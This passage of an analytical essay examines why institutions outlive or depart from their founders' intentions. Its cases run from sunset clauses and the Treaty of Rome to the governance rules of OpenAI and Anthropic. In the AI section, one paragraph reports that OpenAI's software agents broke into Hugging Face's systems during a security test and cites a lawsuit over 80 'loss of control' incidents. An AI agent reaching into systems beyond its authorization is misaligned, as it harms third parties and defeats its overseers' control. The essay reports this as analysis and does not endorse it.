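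Renewal can also turn a temporary rule into a permanent one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The GATT, a trade agreement that began as a provisional arrangement, lasted almost half a century.

Sunset clauses in American law have had mixed results. The 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic "assault weapons" expired after ten years because Congress did not renew it. The Patriot Act, passed a few weeks after the attacks of September 2001, set an end date for 16 of its surveillance powers. Congress made 14 of these permanent in 2006 and renewed the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020.

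Legislators sometimes set an end date for reasons other than caution. Many of the US tax cuts of 2001 were due to expire after ten years, chiefly because a Senate rule made it much harder to pass a bill that would increase the deficit beyond that period. Most supporters wanted the cuts to be permanent, and most of the cuts eventually became so. The sunset clause helped supporters pass the cuts while leaving the long-run cost for later.

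Sunset laws have a patchy record. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, about three dozen American states passed laws that would close agencies automatically unless the legislature renewed them. About a dozen states later repealed or suspended these laws, partly because the reviews took so much time. In Lewis's more systematic data, agencies that Congress or a president had set up as temporary had nearly four times the yearly risk of closing, other things being equal. So an end date seems to matter, at least for organisations with a limited job to do.

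An expiry date matters much less when the person who can renew a power also uses it. In the 1970s the US Congress discovered that four national emergencies were still in force, the oldest declared in 1933. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency now ends after a year unless the president renews it. In 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency so he could freeze the Iranian government's assets. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but presidents of both parties have kept renewing the emergency, saying that relations with Iran are still not normal and that the two countries have not finished carrying out the 1981 settlement.

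In 2025 more than forty national emergencies were in force, most of them used for economic sanctions. A list of current emergencies has the same flaw as Kaufman's list of agencies, because it leaves out the ones that presidents have ended. Still, the yearly deadline has clearly not made emergencies short.

The 1976 law had a second safeguard, which let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both houses, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in another case that Congress could not use votes of this kind to overrule the executive. Congress then changed the law, and the president can now veto an attempt to end an emergency. President Donald Trump did so twice in 2019, after both houses had voted to end his emergency on the Mexican border. Congress was not especially short-sighted in 1976, since it was trying to prevent a long-term problem, but it misjudged what the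 courts would allow. The rule stayed in force and now does something quite different from what Congress wanted.

### Whether founders "rarely" keep control

Proper frequency data exist only for persistence, and they mostly cover American agencies and national constitutions. There is evidence that elections push politicians towards quick rewards, but no count of how many founders yield to this pressure. The electoral studies show that parties can badly misjudge a rule, but not how often this happens with electoral laws in general, let alone with courts or regulators.

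Mismatch is the hardest link to count, because large datasets seldom record what the founders wanted. Lewis knew which party was in power when an agency began, but not what the agency's supporters hoped it would do. Even in the Polish case, the Communists' aims were mixed. They seem clearly to have wanted seats, but they also wanted the opposition to share responsibility for a failing economy, and they got that second result, though not really on the terms they intended.

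The statistics therefore neither establish nor refute Pierson's claim that founders "rarely" have tight control over how institutions develop. They do limit how often one version of it can hold. If only about 45 per cent of agencies survive for twenty years, no more than 45 per cent can display all four links over that period, because an agency that closes has not persisted. The full chain, from a short-sighted founding to a lasting institution that nobody wanted, probably occurs in only a minority of American agencies.

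But a founder whose agency falls to political opponents after ten years has also lost control of it. So Pierson could be right that founders rarely keep control, even where the reason has little to do with path dependence.

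## Historical cases studied in detail

Datasets mostly leave out founders' aims, but convention debates, private letters and committee reports sometimes record them. Pierson draws on four cases where historians have read such records: the committees of the US House of Representatives, the US Senate, the Canadian federation and the equal-pay article of the European treaties. The world trade agreement of 1947 and an American law on nuclear accidents are useful comparisons because the founders of both wrote that their rules would be temporary.

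### Henry Clay's committees

A standing committee is a permanent group of legislators who handle one subject, such as taxes or farming. When Henry Clay of Kentucky became Speaker of the House in 1811, the House still sent most business elsewhere, often to temporary committees formed for a single bill. John Aldrich and Kenneth Shepsle count 10 standing committees in 1811 and 26 in 1825, when Clay left the House, in their essay *Explaining Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen's book has the same title).

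As Speaker, Clay chose the members of committees, so every new committee gave him more places to hand out. According to Shepsle, Clay and his allies expanded the committee system for immediate political gain without considering its long-term effects, which "could hardly have been anticipated, much less desired, by Clay". Pierson adopts this reading and uses the committees as his main example of a by-product.

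Clay played a smaller part than this suggests. Six of the sixteen new committees were created together in 1816, after Henry St George Tucker of Virginia proposed them as a check on government spending. In 1822, when Clay was out of Congress, the House let all its standing committees introduce bills without first asking permission, which did much to make them powerful. The Senate created eleven standing committees in December 1816, although it had no Speaker with favours to distribute. Gerald Gamm and Shepsle himself weighed Clay's ambitions against the needs of a growing legislature in a 1989 article. Congress had more members and more business after the War of 1812, and state legislatures had long used committees, so Congress might well have built such a system without him.

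If so, a functional explanation works better here than Pierson allows, because committees still divide up the work, as members wanted them to.

There is also no known record of what Clay expected. Shepsle's inference is reasonable, since hardly anyone in 1811 could have imagined how committee chairmen would use their power a century later. But for the same reason, Clay's neglect of those effects doesn't show that he had a short horizon. The system has lasted, even though Congress cut the number of House committees from 48 to 19 in 1946. No one can say whether it disappointed its founders without knowing what they hoped for.

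### The Senate and the state legislatures

The delegates who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 had state legislatures choose senators. James Madison wrote in *The Federalist* that this would give state governments a role in forming the federal government and so protect the states' authority.

Pierson relies on a 1955 article by the political scientist William Riker for what happened next. Legislatures sent their senators instructions on how to vote, and some senators obeyed or resigned. John Tyler of Virginia resigned in 1836 rather than vote to erase a censure of President Andrew Jackson from the Senate's records. But a legislature couldn't remove a senator who ignored its instructions, and over time more senators ignored them.

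Candidates also began to appeal directly to voters. In 1858 Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas debated across Illinois even though neither was on the ballot; voters were electing the legislators who would choose the senator. By 1912 as many as 29 of the 48 states had some way for voters to pick senators, and the Seventeenth Amendment extended popular election to the rest the following year.

The founders knew that state legislatures had little control over senators. Under the Articles of Confederation, each state paid its delegates and could recall them at any time. The Constitution gave senators six-year terms and federal pay, with no recall. Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate who opposed the Constitution, warned his state's legislature within months that senators would be independent of their states. New York's ratifying convention debated a power of recall in 1788, and Alexander Hamilton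 spoke against it because he wanted senators who could resist passing moods in their states.

Pierson writes as though the founders all intended senators to act as delegates of their states. Some did, and the outcome differed from what they intended, but Martin foresaw it and Hamilton wanted something like it.

State legislatures' support for the amendment is also odd, because it took away their power to choose senators. Three-quarters of the states had to approve it, and they did so in less than eleven months. David Schleicher, a law professor, suggested a reason in a 2014 article, "The Seventeenth Amendment and Federalism in an Age of National Political Parties". As long as legislators chose senators, people voted for legislators according to national politics, so a member who had done good work on schools or roads could lose his seat over tariffs. Legislators hoped that giving up the choice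 of senators would make their own elections about state affairs.

If Schleicher is right, the legislatures gave up a power they could barely use for something they valued more. They may have misjudged that trade too, because most Americans still vote for state legislators along national party lines.

Equal votes for small states are one feature of the Senate that has worked as its sponsors planned. Under the Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote without its consent, and Delaware still has as many senators as California, which has nearly forty times its population. The delegates who insisted on this were planning for the distant future, and they controlled the result far better than the delegates who relied on the legislatures.

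### Canada's provinces

The evidence of misjudgment in Canada is strongest for John A. Macdonald, who led the drafting of the constitution and became the first prime minister. In 1864 he wrongly predicted in a letter to a fellow politician that anyone who lived a normal lifespan would see the national government absorb the provincial ones.

The constitution of 1867 gave Macdonald good reason for confidence. The national government could cancel any provincial law within a year. It appointed the provinces' lieutenant governors and senior judges, and it had a general power to make laws for "peace, order and good government". The provinces received a list of mostly local subjects, including hospitals other than those for sailors.

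Until 1949 Canada's final court of appeal was the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, a group of judges in London. From the 1880s these judges tended to read the national government's general power narrowly and the provinces' power over "property and civil rights" broadly. In 1937, during the Depression, they struck down a national unemployment insurance law on this ground, and Canada had to amend its constitution before it could pass another. National governments cancelled 112 provincial laws, but none after 1943, although the constitution still allows them to. Provincial and local governments now do well over half of Canada's public spending.

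Pierson says the founders left the provinces in charge of matters that seemed trivial. That description fits hospitals, but not property and civil rights. French-speaking politicians led by George-Étienne Cartier insisted on provincial control of the latter to protect Quebec's civil law, and would hardly have joined the federation without strong guarantees. Oliver Mowat, who had helped draft the federation plan in 1864, later became premier of Ontario and won a series of court cases in London against Macdonald's government. The historian Paul Romney argues in *Getting It Wrong* (1999) that Ontario reformers such as Mowat had expected real provincial autonomy from the start.

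Much of Canada's decentralisation may therefore have come about because Macdonald lost to other founders, who had put their own aims into the same document. Probably none of them foresaw the welfare state. A province that ran a few charity hospitals in 1867 was paying for nearly everyone's medical care a century later, which made its old powers far more important. All the founders thus misjudged social policy, but mainly Macdonald and his allies misjudged how the courts would rule. The division of powers has lasted partly because, until 1982, only the British Parliament could amend it, and by custom it did so only when Canadian governments agreed.

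### Equal pay in the Treaty of Rome

Article 119 of the Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community in 1957, required member states to ensure equal pay for men and women. The French government wanted it because France already had equal-pay rules and its employers, especially in textiles, feared competitors who paid women less. France pressed for common social rules across the Community, but Germany resisted and mostly won. According to Pierson, Article 119 was a face-saving concession to France, and the governments expected it to have no practical importance.

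The Treaty of Rome required member states to introduce equal pay for women and men by the end of 1961. Governments missed that deadline and extended it to the end of 1964, with little more success. In the 1970s, as women's movements grew stronger, ministers wanted an easy way to respond and passed several directives, which are European laws that each member state must put into its own law. Catherine Hoskyns interviewed national officials and found that those who had negotiated the directives had no idea how much force these laws would have.

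This is good evidence of both a short horizon and misjudgment, because it comes from participants. Officials have a motive to say afterwards that they never meant to cause so much upheaval, but their governments' reluctance to adopt further directives after 1978 suggests that their surprise was genuine.

The European Court of Justice was responsible for most of what followed. Gabrielle Defrenne, a Belgian air stewardess, had earned less than male colleagues for the same work. In 1976 the Court ruled in her case that people could rely on Article 119 directly in national courts, even if their government had done nothing to apply it. Britain and Ireland had warned about the cost, and the Court limited back pay to people who had already made a claim. In 1984 an Irish parliamentary committee credited the Community with changes that "might otherwise have taken decades", such as maternity leave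 and the end of the "marriage bar", under which employers refused to keep women on after they married.

The most expensive ruling came in 1990. Douglas Barber's employer had made him redundant at 52. Its pension scheme would have paid a woman of his age at once, but men had to wait. The Court decided that pensions from an employer count as pay, so the scheme had to treat both sexes equally. If the ruling had applied to past years of work, it could have cost up to £40 billion in Britain and 35 billion marks in Germany.

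Employers lobbied hard, and the governments unanimously added a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty that excluded pension rights earned before the date of the ruling, except for people who had already started a claim. The governments recovered some control this way, but they did not change the principle of equal pay. In the 1997 Treaty of Amsterdam, they extended it to work "of equal value" and gave the Community clearer powers over equal treatment.

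Article 119 comes closest of these cases to the full chain of four links. Pierson supposed in 1994 that many governments wished the Community had never taken up the subject, but the Amsterdam vote three years later makes that harder to believe of the governments then in office. The article had larger effects than expected in 1957, and later governments came to support the result. Even the French employers' original demand, that competitors be required to pay women equally, gained legal force, though about twenty years too late to help them through the opening of the market.

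### Pierson against Moravcsik

Pierson directed this case against "intergovernmentalism", the view that member governments control European integration. Moravcsik's *The Choice for Europe* (1998) gives the best-known version. Jupille and Parsons (2022), in *Was Anybody Ever a Liberal Intergovernmentalist?*, quote him as saying that the broad lines of integration reflect commercial advantage, the bargaining power of the important governments, and the wish to make promises credible. Helen Wallace describes his account as a picture of "calculating statecraft" in *Review section symposium* (Wallace, Caporaso and colleagues, 1999).

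*Preferences, Power and Institutions in 21st-century Europe* (Moravcsik, 2018) restates the argument, which has three steps. Governments first decide what they want, mostly under pressure from domestic groups with something at stake. They then bargain, and those that could most easily do without an agreement win the most concessions. Finally, they create common institutions so that everyone keeps to the deal. On this view, a government that loses a case in the European Court hasn't necessarily lost control, because it may have accepted that risk to bind the others. France's demand for equal pay fits this view rather well.

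Moravcsik examined the motives behind the main European decisions of Charles de Gaulle, the French president from 1959 to 1969. In records of cabinet meetings, private conversations and other first-hand sources, he counted about five pieces of evidence for economic motives to every one against. De Gaulle had a reputation for putting national grandeur first, and Moravcsik could find no book or article that attributed these decisions primarily to commerce. He allows that geopolitics had an exceptional influence in about a fifth of the episodes in which governments formed their preferences.

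Pierson can accept nearly all of this, including that governments dominate the big negotiations and pursue their own interests there. But he argues that looking at each negotiation separately misses how governments lose control in the years between. The Single European Act of 1986, for instance, let governments decide workplace safety rules by majority vote, because national rules could be trade barriers in disguise. That concern might have justified common standards for products, but the Community went on to regulate how factories operate, often more strictly than any member state had done. The poorer southern members had the most to lose, but they had too few specialists to keep up with the committees.

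Social security is another of Pierson's examples. The founders wanted workers to be able to move between countries, so the treaty provided for some coordination of benefits. After more than 300 court decisions, governments could no longer reserve social benefits for their own citizens or require people to spend them at home. Pierson says governments noticed this only at the end of the 1980s.

An intergovernmentalist can reply that governments could have stopped all this if they had minded enough. Lisa Martin, for example, argued that officials who know what governments will tolerate stay within those limits, so a lack of intervention may mean the governments are content. Pierson answers that even unhappy governments find it difficult to take power back. Changing the treaty requires unanimity, and changing an ordinary European law normally requires a proposal from the Commission, which may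 not want to make one. If each of twelve governments independently had a 90 per cent chance of favouring a reversal, all twelve would agree only about 28 per cent of the time (0.9¹²). The Barber protocol shows that governments can unite when a ruling is expensive enough, but most rulings cost far less.

Pierson quotes a 1993 article in which Moravcsik accepted that the Court's decisions clearly went beyond what most governments had foreseen and wanted. When critics complained in 1999 that his book left out the gradual growth of European law, Moravcsik replied that he had never meant to explain it. He was offering a theory of major bargains, and thought that a single theory of European integration was impossible. By 2018, he claimed that his approach could also cover unintended consequences.

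The narrower position of 1999 is easier to defend, and it is compatible with most of Pierson's argument. But Pierson's examples come from a part of the treaty that the governments that signed it cared little about. Their central project was the customs union, an area with no internal tariffs and a common tariff on imports, and they completed it in July 1968, eighteen months ahead of schedule. The governments of 1957 achieved what they had bargained hardest for, but they misjudged how much the minor clauses would matter.

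### A provisional trade agreement

The founders of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) meant it to be part of a larger International Trade Organization. The United States and its partners were planning that organization in 1947, with rules on employment, investment and commodities as well as tariffs. The Americans did not want to wait for it, because the president's authority to cut tariffs would run out in June 1948. So 23 countries put their tariff cuts into a separate agreement, with enough rules to protect those cuts.

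Governments began to apply the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade "provisionally" in January 1948. They could keep existing laws that conflicted with many of its rules and could leave on sixty days' notice. Under its terms, most of the general rules would lapse once the charter of the new International Trade Organisation took effect.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) was meant to be a temporary arrangement until the International Trade Organization (ITO) was established, but the ITO never came into being. More than fifty governments signed its charter in Havana in March 1948, but the US Congress never voted on it, and President Harry Truman's administration stopped seeking its approval in December 1950. The GATT had no staff of its own and relied on the small office that had been preparing for the ITO. Congress was so wary of the GATT that it added a clause to the 1951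 trade law stating that the law implied neither approval nor disapproval of the agreement.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade nevertheless lasted until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995 and took over its rules. By then the agreement had 128 members, and only four had ever left. Its members had also turned two short articles on complaints into a working system for settling disputes.

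Chad Bown and Douglas Irwin estimate in "The GATT's Starting Point" (2015) that tariffs averaged about 22 per cent in 1947, so the fall under the GATT was smaller than the commonly cited one, from about 40 per cent to below 5. Economists also disagree about how much trade the agreement created. Andrew Rose found little effect in 2004, while Arvind Subramanian and Shang-Jin Wei found a large one in 2007, though mainly for industrial countries. Farming largely escaped the rules, partly because the United States obtained an exemption for its own farm programmes in 1955.

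The June 1948 deadline made the negotiators hurry, but they were also drafting a permanent world organisation, so they can't have been indifferent to the long run. They misjudged Congress, as became clear within three years. The provisional GATT then did much of what they had wanted the organisation to do, so the result differed from their plan in form but hardly in its main purpose. The modest design may even have helped, because the president could accept the GATT without asking a hostile Congress to approve it.

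### Ten years of protection for nuclear power

In the 1950s the US government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. Companies said they would withdraw unless the law limited what they might owe after an accident, since insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provided up to $500 million of government money on top of the insurance and capped total liability at $560 million.

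The law was to cover reactors licensed in the following ten years. The congressional committee responsible for atomic energy expected that by the end of that period engineers would have largely solved the problem of reactor safety and insurers would have enough experience to run a sound programme of their own.

Congress also had a government study, published a few months before the vote, which estimated that in the worst case an accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Compensation under the cap would have covered 8 per cent of that damage. Legislators accepted the risk because experts thought such an accident extremely unlikely, so uncompensated victims were what de Zwart calls a permitted outcome.

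The ten years have become more than a century.

| Year of law | New end date for covering new reactors |
|---|---|
| 1957 | 1967 |
| 1965 | 1977 |
| 1975 | 1987 |
| 1988 | 2002 |
| 2003 | End of 2003 |
| 2005 | End of 2025 |
| 2024 | End of 2065 |

Three times, Congress renewed the law only after the deadline had passed. The lapses had little effect because reactors that already had a licence kept their protection. The deadline threatened only reactors not yet built. Companies planning new reactors had a strong reason to lobby for renewal, while possible victims of a future accident didn't know who they were.

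Renewal also gave Congress chances to improve the law. In 1975 it began to replace the government's money with a shared fund, to which every reactor owner must contribute after a serious accident at any reactor. Owners and insurers together now cover about $16 billion. Scholars of rational design expect an end date to lead to roughly this kind of improvement, though the liability cap has survived every review.

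The forecast about insurers proved wrong. They now offer $500 million per site, which is less in real terms than the $60 million they offered in 1957, worth about $670 million in 2024 prices. No accident has seriously tested the cap. Insurers paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, far below the limit. Estimates of the cap's value to the industry vary widely, and in 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put it at only about $600,000 a year per reactor.

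The sponsors got the private nuclear industry they wanted, but it still needed special protection. It is less clear whether they expected the ten-year limit to hold. Some may have seen it mainly as a way to make a lasting favour easier to pass, as with the tax cuts of 2001.

### How scholars choose their cases

The links hold in very different combinations.

| Case | Short horizon | Misjudgment | Persistence | Mismatch |
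|---|---|---|---|---|
| House committees | No clear evidence | No record | Yes | Unknown |
| US Senate | Weak | Some founders | Equal votes only | Some founders |
| Canada | No | Yes | Yes | Mainly for Macdonald's side |
| Equal pay | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until later governments embraced it |
| GATT | Partly | Yes | Yes | In form, hardly in purpose |
| Price-Anderson | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |

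This table doesn't show how common unintended consequences are, because scholars tend to study cases with surprising and lasting effects. Pierson offers the Senate and Canada only as illustrations and remarks that most students of politics could easily add more. That is surely true, but they could also list many institutions that did what people expected.

Studying surprising cases more often than ordinary ones can badly distort the picture. Suppose that founders lost control of 100 out of 1,000 institutions, and that scholars wrote up 30 per cent of these surprising cases but only 1 per cent of the others. The literature would then contain 30 surprising cases and 9 ordinary ones. A reader would conclude that founders lose control 77 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

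Pierson's opponents have the same problem in reverse. *A meeting ground for history and political science?* (2008) criticizes Moravcsik's early work on the Single European Act for testing the importance of governments by studying a conference between governments, where they were bound to look important. In response to similar criticism of his book, Moravcsik says that he stated his hypotheses openly, looked for evidence on both sides and gave more weight to reliable documents. These are good safeguards against misreading a negotiation, but they can't show what happened outside it.

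A fairer sample would come from a list made at the founding. The Treaty of Rome has 248 articles, and a researcher could draw fifty of them at random instead of beginning with Article 119. Koremenos's random sample of treaties would work equally well if someone followed those treaties for several decades. One team would read only documents from the time of founding and record what each party wanted and expected. A second team, without seeing those notes, would record each rule's effects after ten, thirty and fifty years, including rules that had ended. Both teams would have to agree beforehand on how far an effect must differ from expectations to count as a surprise.

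Even then the estimate would be rough. If ten of the fifty sampled articles had lasting effects that their authors didn't want, the true share for the whole treaty could plausibly be from about 11 to 33 per cent. If 20 per cent of a sample of 200 institutions from a much larger list had such effects, the range would narrow to about 15 to 26 per cent.

Hindsight would still be a problem with famous institutions. Historians who know how Canada turned out can't forget it while they read Macdonald's letters, and they may notice the one in which he was wrong more readily than the ones in which he was right.

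## What happened to the rules AI developers made for themselves

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that build advanced AI models, left fuller records than Macdonald did, and a lawsuit has since made public some of the private messages between OpenAI's founders. Both groups said they were planning for the very long run, which does not fit easily with the view that founders mostly look to the near future. Both have since rewritten their most important rules.

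Founders might rewrite a rule because it rested on a bad forecast, because it has become too expensive for them, or because they have learned a better way to reach the same goal. Companies nearly always say they have learned from experience. If the forecast was bad, it should appear in a dated document. If the rule became too expensive, the people who gain from the change will usually have pressed for it, and they may cite facts that everyone already knew when the founders wrote the rule. Real learning should sometimes make a rule stricter at the company's expense. If every lesson loosens the rules, self-interest is the more likely explanation.

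### A non-profit that needed billions

The founders of OpenAI announced it as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015. They wanted it to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Backers including Elon Musk and Sam Altman had pledged $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this over the next few years.

Their emails mix the same long-run aim with short-term ones. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In November Musk urged him to announce a billion dollars in funding, because a smaller sum would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. A few weeks after OpenAI launched, the researcher Ilya Sutskever wrote that it should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, but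 that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped recruitment. Musk agreed. Both men therefore expected the growing secrecy that people later described as an unforeseen departure from OpenAI's name.

Musk gave roughly $40 million and received no shares, so at least one founder accepted an immediate cost for a distant purpose. But being a non-profit also helped OpenAI immediately, since it attracted researchers whom Google could pay more. The founders had also considered another structure. Musk wrote in November 2015 that an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it would probably be better.

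Like the Polish Communists in 1989, OpenAI's founders misjudged the near future, and their forecast about money soon proved wrong. By 2017 they had concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, but donations over OpenAI's whole history came to only about $130 million. They negotiated over a for-profit company and fell out over who would control it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and to be chief executive, while his colleagues feared giving one man sole power over such a technology. He left the board in February 2018.

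### The cap on profits

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company, controlled by the non-profit, that could take money from investors. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and everything above that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors.

The cap on investors' returns had no effect unless OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history, so its designers were thinking about a remote and extreme outcome. It also required almost no sacrifice in 2019, because few investors would turn down a deal that limited them to a hundredfold return. In Jacobs's terms, it was closer to delayed redistribution than to an investment, and by the time it took effect, the people it limited might be powerful enough to get it changed.

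OpenAI began to loosen the caps on its investors' returns within a few years of adopting them. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that the company would let the caps rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap doubles in less than four years and is about six times as high after ten.

### The board that dismissed Altman

On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal right to do this. Its duty was to OpenAI's mission, not to the investors, and the 2019 structure gave it just this sort of power.

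Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. Like OpenAI's board, the state legislatures that chose US senators had legal power over people they could not control in practice.

Employees had a financial motive, because the dismissal put at risk a planned sale of their stakes in the company's profits, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion. But the board had also told them almost nothing about why it acted, and a law firm that later investigated attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to a dispute about safety. The episode is therefore poor evidence that the staff put money before safety. It more strongly suggests a gap in the design of the 2019 rules. OpenAI limited what investors could do but seems to have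 overlooked what several hundred employees could do by threatening to leave together.

### The 2025 recapitalization and Musk's lawsuit

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its non-profit give up control of the company in return for shares. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, it announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control. In a recapitalization that October, the company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints those directors and can remove them. The recapitalization also removed the profit caps and gave the foundation a stake of about 26 per cent, then worth about $130 billion.

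Whether the Foundation gained from this depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. For simplicity, we assume that under the caps the first $1 trillion would have gone to investors and staff, and the rest to the non-profit.

| Value of the company | Non-profit's part under the caps | Non-profit's part with 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
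| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The Foundation does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is worth less than about 1.35 times the total of the caps, and worse if it is worth more. The Foundation also has a right to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, which would make up some of the difference. But OpenAI designed the cap in 2019 for the possibility of enormous success, and the recapitalization gave up most of the Foundation's benefit in that case in exchange for more money in ordinary ones.

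Altman said in May 2025 that the caps had made sense when it looked as though one AI project might dominate, but not in a world with many strong companies. This explanation presents the change as a result of learning, and the earlier forecast does seem to have been wrong. But investors were also pressing for the change. The Japanese company SoftBank had agreed to lead a $40 billion investment that could shrink to $20 billion unless OpenAI restructured by the end of 2025. The arrival of rivals also does not explain the December 2024 plan, under which the non-profit would have lost control as well. On balance, changed interests explain more of this than learning does. Minutes or valuations showing that the directors would have dropped the caps without pressure from investors would be evidence against this conclusion.

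The 2015 rule also proved harder to undo than OpenAI's later leaders wanted. Because OpenAI was founded as a charity, it could not simply hand its assets to private owners, and two state officials had a say in the change ten years later.

Musk, who by then owned a competitor, xAI, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had betrayed the charitable purpose he had paid for. OpenAI replied that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself, provided he controlled it. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, so the court never decided whether anyone had broken a promise.

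The trial exhibits are more useful here than the verdict. In November 2017, Brockman wrote in his diary that he did not want to say they were committed to the non-profit, because that would prove a lie if they became a company three months later. OpenAI says Musk's lawyers took such passages out of context. The entry is fairly good evidence that Brockman's aims were shifting by 2017, but much weaker evidence of what he intended in 2015.

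In July 2026, OpenAI's software agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. California sued OpenAI that November, barely a year after the company adopted its new structure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and that a culture of putting growth ahead of safety is to blame. Bonta is one of the two officials who had allowed the recapitalization after negotiating safety conditions with OpenAI.

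### Anthropic's promise to pause

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first safety framework of its kind, and other developers and later some legislators borrowed from it. Under the policy, Anthropic would test its models for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. Each level of ability required a matching level of safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards were not ready in time.

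The policy worked as planned at least once. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, so it released the model under the stricter safeguards it had prepared.

Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic now says it would delay development if it was leading the race and also thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. In place of the old commitment, it publishes safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. The company also said that its tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that no company could reach the highest levels of security by itself.

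Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read an early draft and told *Time* that it showed methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the technology. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

Of Anthropic's reasons, competition is the least convincing as something it learned only later. The 2023 policy already allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an emergency if a reckless actor was close to causing a catastrophe, and the 2024 version added that it might lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without comparable ones. The promise was therefore never quite unconditional, and Anthropic had considered competitors from the start. The trouble with the tests is more plausibly something it learned later, because in 2023 hardly anyone had tried to run such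 tests on a strong model.

Anthropic's interests had changed as well. Investors had valued it at $380 billion less than two weeks before the new version, so a pause would have cost it far more than in 2023. But it still kept some expensive rules. In the same week as the new version, it refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them.

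Separating these explanations would require knowing what Anthropic's staff expected in early 2026. The timing would look bad if they thought the old policy was about to force a pause, but the company's account of unclear tests would be more believable if they thought a pause was years away.

The revised policy is already being tested. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agree with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but think it plausible that these had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, judging that Anthropic had already passed the point its policy calls "dramatic acceleration", as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish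 has promised an analysis of where the company stands against the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If Anthropic accepts the finding and makes a sacrifice as a result, that will be evidence that the looser policy still binds it, whereas redefining the threshold would suggest that it does not.

The promise to pause lasted 29 months, so whatever Anthropic's reasons for dropping it, the persistence link fails here.

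### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders also created a body to check the company in case their own good intentions did not last. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the 2023 design, in which five trustees with no financial stake in the company would hold a special class of stock that let them choose and remove some of the directors. The trustees were meant to act in extreme events, when the pressure to be first to market might outweigh concern about the danger of releasing a model. The company did not expect them to interfere in everyday business.

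*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan for the trustees to choose one of five directors at first, then two, then three, reaching a majority within four years in any case. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and said it was phasing in the trustees' power because it wanted the chance to correct mistakes and thought a young company works better with fewer people to consult. A sceptic could add that the founders gave up hardly any control in 2023 and put off the larger sacrifice for up to four years.

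The same document openly addresses a problem Goodin raised about institutions in general. The founders wanted a rule that would be hard to undo, but they also doubted that they had got it right. So they let sufficiently large majorities of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and made the required majorities larger as the Trust gained power. Critics saw this as a central weakness. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch, objects that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the Trust could do anything that stockholders disliked.

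Many of those details came out in October 2026, when Anthropic prepared to go public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share on general matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
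| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters |
| E | Other employees | Certain limited matters only |

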